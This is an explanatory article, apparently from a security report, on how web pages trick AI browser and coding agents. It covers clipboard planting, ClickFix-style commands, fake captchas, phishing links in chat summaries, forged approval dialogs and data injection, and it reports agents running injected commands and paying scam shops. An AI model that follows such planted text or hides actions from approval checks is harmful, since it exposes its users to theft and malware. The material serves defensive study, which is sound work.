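Plain text can also contain hidden characters, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes some with no visible shape. Certain zero-width characters control how neighbouring letters join, which Persian and several Indian scripts need. Direction controls let Arabic and English share a line, but they can also make text appear in a different order from the order the computer stores it in. Tag characters are invisible counterparts of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks, used today mainly in a few flag emoji. Some language models can read a sentence written in tag characters, even though the screen shows nothing.

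A chat box is the most exposed destination for invisible text because the model receives characters that the user can't see. In a terminal, an invisible character is more likely to break a command than to add one, although characters that control text direction can make the line misleading to read.

An attacker who controls the copy button can change the copied text without any of these tricks. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes a malicious browser plugin that sends a programmer's question to two language models, the one she chose and one the attacker runs with instructions to write vulnerable code. The plugin shows her the answer from the model she chose. When she presses "copy code", it puts the matching piece of code from the attacker's model on the clipboard. She may carefully read and approve the code on the screen, then paste different code into her editor. However, the attacker must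 first get the plugin into her browser, and a plugin has far more access than a web page.

Disguises like these mainly help to fool someone who has read the original. When an agent did the browsing, the user hasn't read it, so she can compare the pasted text only with what she remembers copying last.

### The destinations compared

Only one destination below, an ordinary address bar, has a public demonstration that covers the whole path from an agent's click to the user's paste. In the other rows, we infer the agent's part.

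| Where the text goes | What the user must do | What the attacker gains | What the user could have seen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary address bar | Paste the link, open it and enter her details | Passwords and one-time codes | An unfamiliar web address | **Demonstrated with an agent** in Pliny's video, up to the fake page; the theft is inferred |
| Terminal | Paste; also press Enter if there is no line break | Whatever her account can do on the computer | The command, possibly after it has run | **Inferred** with an agent; pastejacking and ClickFix show the paste |
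| Payment field | Paste and confirm the payment | The money | A different account number or wallet address | **Inferred** with an agent; malware does this without one |
| Chat box | Paste and send | Text from the conversation, or misuse of the assistant's access | The added instruction, unless it is invisible | **Inferred** with an agent; Samoilenko showed the paste |
| Address bar that also takes requests | Paste a malformed link and press Enter | A request made with her authority | Odd words at the end of the link | **Inferred** with an agent; Jordà showed the paste |
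| Any address bar, with a valid link to an AI service | Paste and open the link while signed in | Personal data that the service can reach | A long link to a genuine website | **Inferred** with an agent; researchers showed the attack with a click |
| Code editor | Paste the code and use it | A weakness in her software | Code that differs from what she read | **Inferred** with an agent; the EviLLM plugin replaces the copied code |

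## How do agents fare when researchers test them with such traps?

In the Atlas video, the agent clicked, but the user still had to paste the link. Five months earlier, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown an agent doing both the clicking and the pasting.

### AI ClickFix

*AI ClickFix*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration he presented at a workshop in San Francisco on 15 May 2025. He built a web page that imitated a ClickFix scam. Clicking its button copied a command to the clipboard and revealed instructions to open a terminal, paste and press Return. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, visited the page while operating a computer. It clicked the button, opened the terminal, pasted the command and ran it.

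The attack combined a click that had a hidden effect with an ordinary prompt injection, so Claude had a second chance to stop by refusing to run an unknown command. In the café attack, the agent has no decision left to make after the click.

Rehberger writes that refusals were rare and almost disappeared after he revised the page, but he gives no count. He also showed the command as plain text and asked Claude to type it into the terminal, which worked "pretty well". Claude could read this command and ran it anyway, so hiding it was not necessary. Pliny's theory is that his own attack succeeded because the agent never saw the payload, but without counts we can't tell whether hiding the command helped. The model Rehberger tested is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

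The attack now has an entry in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *AI Agent Clickbait* defines the technique as deceptive web content that baits agents into unintended actions, "such as clicking buttons, copying code, or navigating to specific web pages". Zenity, a security company that contributed to the catalogue, says the entry was part of the catalogue's first update of 2026. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, marks the technique as "demonstrated" and lists no mitigations.

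MITRE's definition ends with the agent copying malicious code and executing it on the user's machine, as happened in Rehberger's test. The café button fits only the first half of the definition, because the agent clicks something it shouldn't but a person completes the attack later. MITRE's entry doesn't mention that case.

### A fake captcha for Comet

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes a related trap, which the security company named PromptFix and tested in August 2025. A user receives a message that seems to come from her doctor's office, with a link to blood test results, and asks her agent to deal with it. The linked page shows a captcha, which an agent should hand over to a person, but invisible text on the page says that the agent may solve this one itself by clicking a button. In the test, the agent clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file. CyberInsider identifies the agent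 as Perplexity's Comet.

PromptFix has a similar result without using the clipboard. The agent leaves something on the user's computer that normally does harm only when someone opens it. Guardio doesn't report how many times it ran the test.

Comet behaved inconsistently in another of Guardio's tests, in which the researchers built a fake Walmart shop and told it to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs it refused, in others it asked the user to complete the checkout, and in others it filled in the saved address and card details and paid. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* notes that Comet was supposed to refuse to fill in payment information. Guardio sells protection against scams, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but it did report the refusals.

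Guardio mentions ChatGPT's agent mode, which it describes as a sandboxed browser, but gives no PromptFix result for it. According to Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security*, a Google researcher disclosed in December 2025 that a fake captcha could lead OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, to trigger a file download.

Guardio's remaining test most closely resembles the sandwich story. The researchers sent an email made to look as if it came from a manager at the bank Wells Fargo, with a link to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link, treated the page as genuine and prompted the user to enter her login details. As in the clipboard attack, the agent brings the user to a fake page and she enters her password, but here the agent is still working on her task when she does so.

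### Success rates in larger studies

Three studies used enough tasks to estimate how often agents fall for traps. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against social engineering, such as false urgency or a forged official notice. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its clicks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary requests that led to harm only because of where the agent ended up or what the task involved.

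| Study | Agents | Tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Bots Take the Bait* | Five open-source frameworks, all using GPT-4o | 500 for each framework | 67.5% on average, from 62.6% to 72.0% |
| *Harness Matters* | Six open-source harnesses, each with seven models | 505 for each combination | 32.55% overall |
| *Harness Matters* | Two commercial agents | The same 505 | 16.85% for Claude Computer Use, 15.14% for Gemini Computer Use |
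| Ding and colleagues | Eight stand-alone models and several multi-agent systems | 300, with three runs each | 73.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, above 90% for most others |

These percentages are not comparable. With GPT-4o as its model, the open-source framework Agent-E fell for 70.6% of the traps in *When Bots Take the Bait* but only about 16% in the later *Harness Matters*, even though Xinyi Wu is the first author of both and the later study adapted web pages from the earlier one. Almost a third of the later study's tasks were harmful requests from the user, which Agent-E was good at refusing, and this explains part of the gap. The later study also excludes failed attacks where the agent couldn't perform the action even when openly asked to, but that should raise the attack success rate. Most of the gap presumably comes from differences between the traps.

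The 73.0% figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is based on three runs of each task. Ding and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the agent did something harmful in any of the three, whereas someone who asks her agent to order one sandwich is exposed to only one run. If all tasks were equally difficult and the runs were independent, a success rate of about 35% per run would produce the 73% figure.

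The commercial agents did better than the open-source ones, but their overall rates make them look slightly better against such traps than they are, because those rates also include harmful requests from users. On deceptive web pages alone, the rate was 22.12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.51% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their rates for injected instructions were lower, at 16.67% and 14.29%, possibly because developers have trained their models mainly against text that looks like an instruction. Both models are among their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, so a flagship model might do better.

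### When do agents notice?

Agents in *When Bots Take the Bait* resisted best when an attack asked for something obviously sensitive. Attacks that asked for details such as card or identity numbers succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for attacks that asked the agent to grant a permission, such as camera access. Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful action matched the user's request (81.0%) than when it contradicted the request (about 54%). The café button is an extreme case of a match, because clicking "Add to basket" is exactly what the user wants.

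In a smaller experiment in the same study, agents registered for a course using a form with suspicious extra steps at the end. When a sentence told them that these steps would complete the registration, they followed them 78.4% of the time. Even without such a sentence, they still did so 55.0% of the time. Each agent probably had only about a dozen runs per condition, since every agent's percentage is a multiple of one twelfth.

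*Harness Matters* found the same thing on a larger scale. Some of its traps contained no injected instruction or deceptive message, only an out-of-place element such as a credit-card field in a course-selection form. Against some harnesses, these plain traps worked slightly better than the ones with attack text. Their success rate was 50.00% for SeeAct, compared with 49.37% for traps with attack text, and 41.27% for the text version of Browser Use, compared with 36.30%. After inspecting the logs, the researchers concluded that phrases typical of an attack can make the model more cautious, while a plain form field contains no such cue.

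This is the best available support for Pliny's theory, but it is indirect because the agents could see the credit-card field, whereas Pliny's link was in a script. The differences are also small. Still, the evidence suggests that a page that never addresses the agent may be at least as dangerous as one that gives it orders.

The timing of the trap matters too. Ding and colleagues found that models' safety behaviour mostly activates in the first few steps of a task and rarely later. An agent would therefore be less likely to catch a tampered ordering page that it reaches after searching for cafés and comparing menus. Splitting a task among several agents, so that each saw only a harmless-looking piece of the work, made things worse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%.

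*Harness Matters* also found that a more capable harness is not necessarily safer. Skyvern 2.0 was capable of the required action in 85.25% of tasks, more than any other harness, but avoided the harmful action in only 58.01% of those. For Agent-E, the figures were 61.33% and 79.76%. A more capable agent would be more exposed to a click with a hidden effect, because an agent that fails to press "Add to basket" never triggers the trap.

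### Tests of misleading clicks

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (May 2026) argues that research on agentic browsers has concentrated on prompt injection and neglected older web scams designed for people. The researchers listed 20 attacks of both kinds, built 18 and repeated 14 on four models from several companies. They found that ten established web threats reappear in agentic browsers, often in a stronger form. The paper's abstract doesn't mention the clipboard, although clipboard attacks would fit its argument well.

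Some tests resemble the café button example more closely because the agent's choice of click is reasonable. In one by Jones and colleagues, the user asked Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page had a button labelled "Enter the blog", positioned over a hidden form from another site. When Operator clicked it, it submitted a simulated payment, which looked in the logs like the user's own action. This was a single case study, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

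*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) tests a similar trick, in which the page changes between the agent's screenshot and its click. In one version of the attack, the page placed a transparent layer over the button during that interval, so the click landed on the layer. The attack succeeded in 91% to 100% of trials on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus, with 45 trials per model. The rates are almost the same even though the models differ considerably in age and ability. That makes sense if the problem is what the model can see, because better judgement doesn't help with a change that happened after the screenshot.

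The café trap should be even easier to set up because the button doesn't have to change or cover anything, but nobody seems to have measured how often it works.

An agent can do harm with a single click even without the clipboard. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text on a web page led browser agents to authorise access that the user had not mentioned in the task. The agents did this with one button press or form submission in every undefended attack run in the main evaluation.

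### What the scores leave out

If a benchmark included the tampered café page, it might well give the agent full marks. The sandwich is in the basket, and the agent hasn't revealed a card number, downloaded a file or granted a permission. *When Bots Take the Bait* and *Harness Matters* look for those kinds of harm from web pages. *When Bots Take the Bait* checks the agent's log of planned actions, while *Harness Matters* has the page report clicks, submitted text, downloads and permission requests. A link that the page's own script puts on the clipboard would appear in neither record. *Harness Matters* counts it as a successful defence when an agent can take the harmful action but doesn't.

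Ding and colleagues judge a task by its outcome, but their test would still miss the delayed harm of the clipboard attack. They score an agent as safe if it visits a phishing site without submitting personal information. That rule is sensible when the agent is the only possible victim, but in the clipboard attack the user submits the information, an hour after the test would have ended.

The scores can also exaggerate the danger, because the user may never open a downloaded file or paste a planted link. The chance that one visit to the café's page ends in a stolen password is roughly the chance that the click writes the link, times the chance that the user pastes it in time, times the chance that she then enters her password. With invented figures of 90%, 5% and 30%, the result is about 1.4%. A test that counted the attack as successful once the link reached the clipboard would give a success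 rate of 90%, while one that ignored the clipboard would give zero.

### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

No published study appears to follow a payload from an agent's click to a user's later paste. There also seem to be no clipboard results for the most capable models now in use.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes automated attacks on personal agents, does at least treat the clipboard as a target. Its list of attack types includes "Clipboard and Dataflow Confusion", which covers copying, pasting and other transfers in which information ends up in the wrong place or hidden content travels along with visible content. Under this definition, the failure lies in how the data's source, content and destination relate to each other. The definition fits the café link well, while a list of forbidden agent actions would miss it.

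The closest thing to a test of the whole chain involves a different shared interface, the agent's own memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) introduces WhisperBench, a benchmark that tests whether planted text gets into an agent's memory, whether the agent's reply to the user reveals this, and whether the text changes the agent's later behavior. An agent can therefore fail even if its reply looks normal.

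The same design would work for the clipboard. Checking whether the payload arrived would be easy, because a test machine can read its own clipboard after every run, and researchers could read the agent's final message to see whether it mentioned the change. Measuring the later effect is much harder. WhisperBench can give the agent another task, but a clipboard study would need people who paste the text during their own work without knowing about the test.

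## Why do users paste without checking?

A clipboard attack usually fails if the user reads the pasted text and notices that it is wrong. The text is normally on her screen and would take a few seconds to read. Most people don't check it, which is reasonable because pastes rarely go wrong.

### Why the change goes unnoticed

Computers normally don't show what the clipboard holds. The user finds out by pasting, and by then the text is already in the address bar or the payment form.

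Until she pastes, a user relies on her memory of having copied something. She remembers what it was for, but probably not the exact text, since people copy long strings largely to avoid reading and typing them. The woman who copied her company's sign-in address before ordering a sandwich knows what the link was for, but might not know whether it contained a hyphen. If she had asked the agent to copy something for her, such as a tracking number, she might never have seen the original.

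A delay makes it harder to connect the paste with its cause. ESET (2026), a threat report from the Slovak security company, describes a fake ad blocker that waits 60 minutes before showing an error message, which leads to instructions for running a malicious command. ESET believes the delay is meant to make victims less likely to link the trouble to installing the ad blocker. In the sandwich story, the user's other work creates a similar delay without any effort from the attacker.

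Many programs give users little time to check what they paste. A terminal may run a pasted line before the user can read it, unless it shows a warning first, as Apple's now does for some pastes. A link pasted into a browser's address bar doesn't open until the user presses Enter, but people who paste links all day press it almost automatically, and some browsers have a "Paste and go" command that pastes the link and opens it in one step.

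Checking every paste would also be a poor use of time. Suppose an attacker replaces one paste in 10,000 and each check takes three seconds. The user would spend more than eight hours checking for each replacement she caught, and for most people the true rate of replacement is presumably far lower. It makes more sense to check only the pastes that matter, such as payment details, but people may not check even those thoroughly.

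### Partial checks of payment addresses

Cryptocurrency users have an unusually strong reason to check what they paste, because nobody can normally reverse a payment to the wrong address. Some of them use a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the secret key for their payments and has no internet connection of its own. Before approving a payment, the device shows the recipient's address on its screen and asks the owner to press a button. In *EthClipper*, Ivanov and Yan (2021) built an attack designed to get past this final check.

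Their program runs on the victim's computer and watches the clipboard. When an address for the cryptocurrency Ethereum appears there, the program sends it to a server with a large database of addresses the attacker controls. The server returns one that matches the beginning and end of the original, and the program puts it on the clipboard. The victim pastes it into the wallet's software. The device correctly displays the attacker's address, but the victim sees familiar characters at both ends and presses the button to approve the transaction.

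Ivanov and Yan assumed that people compare at most the first four and last four characters of an address. They based this on their own observations and informal conversations with several users, and the wallet makers they contacted broadly agreed. A representative of ShapeShift, which makes the KeepKey wallet, told them that "most users either verify the first/last characters or none at all". MetaMask, a popular Ethereum wallet, may encourage the habit by replacing about 80% of an address with an ellipsis.

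To get an address that looks right, an attacker has to generate accounts at random until one matches. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal characters, each with 16 possible values. The chance that a random address matches eight chosen characters is therefore 1 in 16^8, so a match takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. The chance of success within n tries is roughly 1 − e^(−n/16^8), which gives about 63% after 4.3 billion tries and 95% after three times as many.

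Nobody could do this in the few seconds between a copy and a paste, so the attacker has to do it in advance. An address that doesn't resemble one victim's may resemble another's, so the attacker keeps every address whose pattern isn't already in the database. The same formula gives the share of possible eight-character patterns that the database covers. Each extra character multiplies the work and the storage by 16.

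| Matching characters | Average tries to match one address | Storage for a complete database |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 6.5 megabytes |
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 416 gigabytes |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 104 terabytes |
| 11 | 17.6 trillion | 1.6 petabytes |

The researchers took ten characters, a quarter of the address, as the practical limit for a match. Storage for the database would have cost less than $4,200 in 2021. They estimated that five office computers could fill enough of it in about three months to match half of all addresses.

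Ivanov and Yan ran the attack three times on each of four hardware wallets, and it worked as expected. The server answered in about two seconds, faster than the person copying and pasting in all 12 runs. These runs show that the software works, but they didn't test whether it would fool an unsuspecting owner. For that, Ivanov and Yan cite a small study by Almutairi and Al-Megren in which 30% of KeepKey users failed to notice a substitute Bitcoin address that shared 20% of its characters with the original. Most people in that study did notice, but a thief can still profit when most attempts fail.

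The researchers doubt that people check more carefully when more money is at stake. They point to a 2016 attack on an Ethereum program that held investors' money. It cost about $50 million, and none of the investors had noticed the bug behind it, although experts already knew that type of bug well. The comparison is weak because finding a bug requires understanding code, while comparing two addresses only takes patience. A patient user could also check the capital letters. Ethereum software often capitalises some of the letters in an address according to a formula, and a lookalike would probably have different capitals.

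EthClipper requires malware that can read the clipboard, which a web page usually can't do. But an attacker who tampers with an invoice page knows the genuine address in advance and has time to prepare a lookalike. EthClipper's estimate implies that one office computer could try about 19,000 addresses a second, so it would take less than three days on average to match eight characters. If the agent then copies the lookalike from the page, a user who never saw the genuine address has nothing to compare it with.

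### Looking for content that doesn't belong

People can miss foreign content even when they are looking for it. Arshad (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Content Inclusion in Web Browsers*, tested whether 80 students could spot advertisements that browser extensions had added to shopping sites. He split them into two groups of 40 and gave each group three extensions. With each extension, the students visited Amazon, Walmart and Alibaba and reported anything that didn't seem to come from the site.

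One extension, Auto Zoom, added three advertisements to Amazon's page, and 34 of the 40 students who used it (85%) noticed none of them. The other two extensions those students used showed pop-ups, which more of them recognised as foreign to the site, but many still missed the pop-ups or, when asked about them, said they belonged to the site.

The result is striking because the students knew what to look for, unlike someone who pastes a link without checking it. But it doesn't tell us how many people would miss a planted link. Auto Zoom's advertisements were the hardest to spot of the three extensions the group used. Amazon also shows many advertisements of its own, so the students had to guess who had placed each item, while a user who pastes a link has some memory of what she copied.

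The students identified significantly more of the advertisements when Arshad gave them a modified browser that drew a coloured border around content an extension had added, although a small number didn't recognise the border as a marker. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because every student did the unaided test first and then heard an explanation of what the experiment was about.

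### People who run text they haven't read

The spread of ClickFix suggests that many people will paste planted text and run it. ESET (2025) reported that detections between December 2024 and May 2025 were more than 500% higher than in the previous half-year. ClickFix made up nearly 8% of all attacks ESET's products blocked, second only to phishing. Detections then fell, but ESET found that they rose by 108% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, without reaching their earlier peak. The company thinks the true numbers are higher, because its products record later stages of the same attacks under other names.

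These figures count lures, so they can include people who never pasted anything because their security software blocked the fake captcha page. Microsoft wrote in August 2025 that ClickFix campaigns were targeting thousands of devices every day, but that figure also doesn't measure how many people ran the command. The scam can be worthwhile for attackers even if very few do. In one campaign that Microsoft observed, advertisements on film-piracy sites could send tens of thousands, and possibly hundreds of thousands, of visitors a day to scam pages. If 100,000 people a day saw a ClickFix page and one in a thousand followed its instructions, the attackers would gain 100 computers a day.

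Windows keeps a history of commands that users have successfully launched from the Run dialog, and Microsoft shows a ClickFix command in one such history. A count of computers with entries like this would be much better evidence of actual pasting than a count of lures.

Microsoft (2025) listed ClickFix first among the tactics that its Defender Experts team, which looks for intrusions on customers' systems, had seen attackers use to get in. SC Media described it as the most common method of initial access, and it reportedly featured in 47% of the team's notifications. But Microsoft's incident responders, who investigate break-ins, classified only 10% of that year's cases as social engineering and 6% as phishing, with no separate category for ClickFix. The two teams' figures may differ partly because customers stop many ClickFix attacks before they need an investigation.

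The figures for the year to June 2026 are also hard to interpret. Microsoft (2026) still names ClickFix among the main ways attackers exploit people, but its summary of the year's findings gives no count of ClickFix attacks. Phishing rose from 7% to 23% of the intrusions the responders investigated, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Social engineering fell from 15% to 7% over the same period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. A ClickFix attack that begins with an email could belong in either category. The figures for 2025 also differ from those in the previous year's report, so Microsoft may have changed how it sorts cases.

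InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) gives an even larger figure, attributing 73.3% of initial access attempts to user execution, valid accounts, social engineering and phishing combined. That total includes attackers who logged in with a working password, so it is little help in estimating how often people paste commands.

In IT Brew's *The technical controls that stop a ClickFix*, Ryan Chapman, who teaches at the cybersecurity training company SANS Institute, recalls that in 2024 he had trouble believing users would paste malicious commands themselves. He took ClickFix scams more seriously once attackers began imitating captchas, which have always asked people to do odd things to prove they are human. His team now encounters these scams every day.

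Victims often don't know what they are looking at. Microsoft thinks attackers prefer the Run dialog because most of their targets are unfamiliar with it. Many of the commands also contain a phrase such as "I am not a robot", followed by a made-up verification number. Someone who glances at the pasted text may see that phrase and feel reassured.

ClickFix victims paste because a page instructs them to, whereas a clipboard attack through an agent relies on habit. It is hard to say which would work more often. A ClickFix page can get a visitor to paste within seconds, but its instructions are strange, and many visitors presumably leave. When a link is planted through an agent, the user doesn't have to do anything unusual, because she was going to paste a link anyway. But she may copy something else first, and nobody is hurrying her.

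### Watching an agent work

Users who are unlikely to check what they paste might instead catch the problem earlier, while the agent is working. OpenAI advised Atlas users on a help page to "use caution and monitor ChatGPT activities when using agent mode" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*). Willison complains in the same post about having to watch constantly.

Watch Mode, one of the defences Stuckey listed, requires users to watch the agent on sensitive sites rather than just advising it. The user has to keep the agent's tab in front, and the agent pauses if she switches to another. This keeps the page on her screen, but she could still be looking at her phone.

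Watching an agent is also dull. Willison compared agent mode to a first-time computer user painstakingly learning to use a mouse. People delegate a task so they can do something else in the meantime, and someone who has to watch the agent throughout might as well do the task herself.

A user who watches the agent could stop it from making mistakes that appear on the screen, such as ordering ten sandwiches or typing her card number into the wrong site. But watching doesn't help with the tampered café page, where everything on the screen looks right.

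OpenAI's description of agent mode also gave users little reason to think about the clipboard. The help page listed things the agent could not do, including running code in the browser, downloading files and accessing other apps on the computer. The passage Willison quotes does not mention the clipboard. A user could reasonably have concluded that nothing the agent did on a café's website would affect what she later pasted elsewhere.

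Asking the user for approval would not solve this problem. Even if the approval dialog had accurately said that the agent wanted to click "Add to basket", she would have said yes, because that was the task. The dialog may also describe the action inaccurately, and more frequent requests would probably get her used to approving without reading.

Approvals on hardware wallets can fail even though the conditions are much better than for an AI agent's requests. The wallet requires approval only when money is about to move, and its screen shows the destination address, which would expose the attack. Yet in the experience of ShapeShift's representative, most owners check a few characters at most. A user asked to approve an agent's click on a café's website would have less information, because the request would contain nothing about the clipboard.

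If she became suspicious afterwards, she would probably check her browsing history first. According to OpenAI's help page, Atlas did not add pages visited in agent mode to that history. The café's page would therefore be missing, which would make the source harder to trace, although her conversation with ChatGPT might still mention the order.

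## What else does an agent write that its user trusts?

Users don't usually see clipboard text until they paste it, but they can see a chat answer, an approval dialog or a line in a terminal as soon as the agent writes it. An attacker who uses one of these visible outputs therefore usually needs text that looks like the agent's normal output.

### Links and alerts in chat answers

In May 2026, the security company Permiso showed that a web page could put a phishing link into ChatGPT's summary of that page. For the test in *ChatGPhish*, the researchers added a paragraph to a README, the introductory page of a software project on GitHub. The paragraph contained an instruction to end any summary with an account notice in a set format. They then opened the page in Firefox and chose the option to summarise it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary of the project, followed by a notice about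 a new device on the user's account and a link to a site the researchers had chosen.

This was ordinary indirect prompt injection, but the rest of the attack depended on how the ChatGPT website displays answers. The model writes in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and images. The website turned the attacker's Markdown into a working link, loaded any images automatically, and didn't label the page's material to distinguish it from ChatGPT's own. Firefox only passed the page's content along, and Permiso doesn't consider this a browser bug.

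A fake alert about a ChatGPT account looks fairly normal in ChatGPT's own window. A page could display the same alert without a model's help, but it would look odd in the middle of a software manual. The user might also never reach the planted paragraph on the page, since people ask for summaries to avoid reading the whole thing.

Permiso also tried two versions with images. In one, the answer contained a QR code for the user to scan with her phone. On a computer, she can hover over a link to preview its address, and her password manager may warn her about the wrong domain, but neither protection helps when her phone opens the page. The other used a tracking image. When the user's browser loaded it, the attacker received her IP address, her browser type and the time of the answer. That is enough to confirm that a particular target had read the page through ChatGPT. Unlike the image in Samoilenko's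 2023 attack, this one carried no text from the conversation.

The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that Permiso hosted, so it doesn't depend on GitHub. Permiso gives no success rate and reports no victims. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day of publication, which at least suggests the result was not a fluke.

Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it. OpenAI first classified a fuller report as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an issue someone else had reported. Permiso published on 29 May, and eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* found no sign of a fix at that point. The "duplicate" label suggests that OpenAI already knew about the weakness or something close to it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed it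 since.

### Shared conversations

In December 2025, the security companies Huntress and Kaspersky reported a scam that used ChatGPT's feature for publishing a conversation as a web page. Without needing prompt injection, scammers had ChatGPT write what looked like a guide for Mac users, for example on freeing disk space or installing Atlas. They then published the conversation and got it in front of people searching Google for help. The guide's main step was to paste a command into the Mac's terminal, and the command installed malware that steals passwords.

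This is ClickFix with OpenAI's website in place of the fake captcha page. The scammer was the user in the original conversation, so ChatGPT was answering its user's request. The victim was a stranger who later saw what looked like helpful instructions at a genuine chatgpt.com address. Checking the domain would have reassured her, as it would with the Copilot links that carry a prompt.

The sharing feature worked as intended, so there is no obvious bug to fix. OpenAI can remove a malicious conversation after someone reports it, but the scammer can easily publish another.

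### Forged approval dialogs

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends approval dialogs to protect against prompt injection. In September 2025, the software security company Checkmarx showed that an attacker could influence what such a dialog displays. Checkmarx named the attack "Lies-in-the-Loop", after the phrase "human in the loop".

In Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, researchers posted a GitHub issue, normally a bug report or a request, containing instructions to AI agents. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to deal with the issue. Claude Code followed the instructions and proposed a routine status check with a second command attached and a very long passage of text after it. It asked for approval as it should, but the passage pushed both commands off the top of the terminal window. The user saw only the end of the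 passage and a question about whether to proceed.

In a more convincing version, the passage was a report of a serious security flaw, so approving the request seemed to fix it. The hidden command only opened the calculator, but it could have been any command the user's account could run. Checkmarx reports that every developer who tried the test approved the command, but doesn't say how many there were. It also warns that the attack doesn't work every time.

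Anthropic replied that the attack was outside its threat model and that users are responsible for reviewing the whole prompt before they accept it, scrolling up if necessary. That position is defensible for this attack, because the harmful command was in the dialog and a patient user could have found it. But that is a lot to expect of people who have become used to approving requests.

Scrolling up may not be enough either. Checkmarx's December 2025 follow-up, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, points out that an attacker can also put harmless text before the command, so the top of the dialog looks innocent. The researchers also manipulated the one-line description that Claude Code adds of what it is about to do.

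They also found a related weakness in Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot Chat, which treated Markdown inside a proposed command as formatting. An attacker might use this to end the box containing the real command early and draw a second box with a harmless one. However, Copilot Chat applied the formatting only after the user had answered, so the demonstration couldn't have changed anyone's decision. Microsoft closed the report in November 2025 without a fix, because the behaviour required several unusual steps from the user and didn't reproduce reliably.

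### False data in a trusted format

Claude Code wrote Checkmarx's misleading dialogs because it followed planted instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues produced similar dialogs without planting any instructions (*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, 2026).

Their method exploits the mixture of material in an agent's input. Besides the user's instruction (I), the input contains trusted data (T), such as the name of a comment's author, which the website supplies. It also contains untrusted data (U), such as the text of the comment, which anyone could have written. The attacker can only add something (A) to the untrusted part. In ordinary prompt injection, the model's output is almost what it would have been if A were part of the instruction:

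LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, the output is almost what it would have been if A were part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

The agent still carries out the user's task, but it works from false information.

Software uses punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets to separate an author's name from the text of a comment. An attacker can imitate this layout inside a comment, so that it seems to contain a second comment by somebody else. A conventional program would treat all of it as one comment, because the imitation doesn't follow the format's exact rules. A language model is less strict and often mistakes the imitation for a second comment.

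Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on widely used agents.

| What the attacker fakes | What the agent does | Agents affected | What the approval dialog displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button, in a product review | Clicks "Buy Now" while trying to read more reviews | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser | In Claude in Chrome, the website but not the button |
| The author of a comment on a bug report | Installs the attacker's software package | Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI | In Claude Code, the command and a note that the project's maintainer had suggested the package |
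| The record of a code review | Adds malicious code to the user's project | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | In Claude Code, the command to accept the proposed change, with no description of the code |

The first attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gave the elements of a page random identifiers that the attacker could not predict.

On separate benchmarks, Choi and colleagues found that six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mistook the attacker's data for trusted data in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests using JSON, a common data format, and in 33.3% to 100% of tests using fake buttons on web pages. In a simulated office and banking environment, an agent using GPT-5.2 fell for 49.1% of 108 data injections but only 0.2% of 935 ordinary prompt injections. OpenAI had apparently trained the model well to ignore planted instructions, but that training did little to protect it against planted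 data.

Added defences mostly didn't solve the problem. A filter that scans the input for planted instructions detected none of the 108 attacks. Only strict tracking of where each piece of data came from blocked them all, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

Another defence had a second model check whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. It correctly identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14, so a person reviewing the other 13 warnings would have received a misleading explanation.

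These percentages don't measure how often a person would approve a misleading dialog, because the study didn't ask people to review any. The models are also from late 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but the paper doesn't mention any fixes.

The same technique can affect chat answers. Choi and colleagues sent emails that imitated the format in which ChatGPT and Claude receive messages. When a user asked who had written such an email, the assistants named the wrong person.

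### Why careful reading may not help

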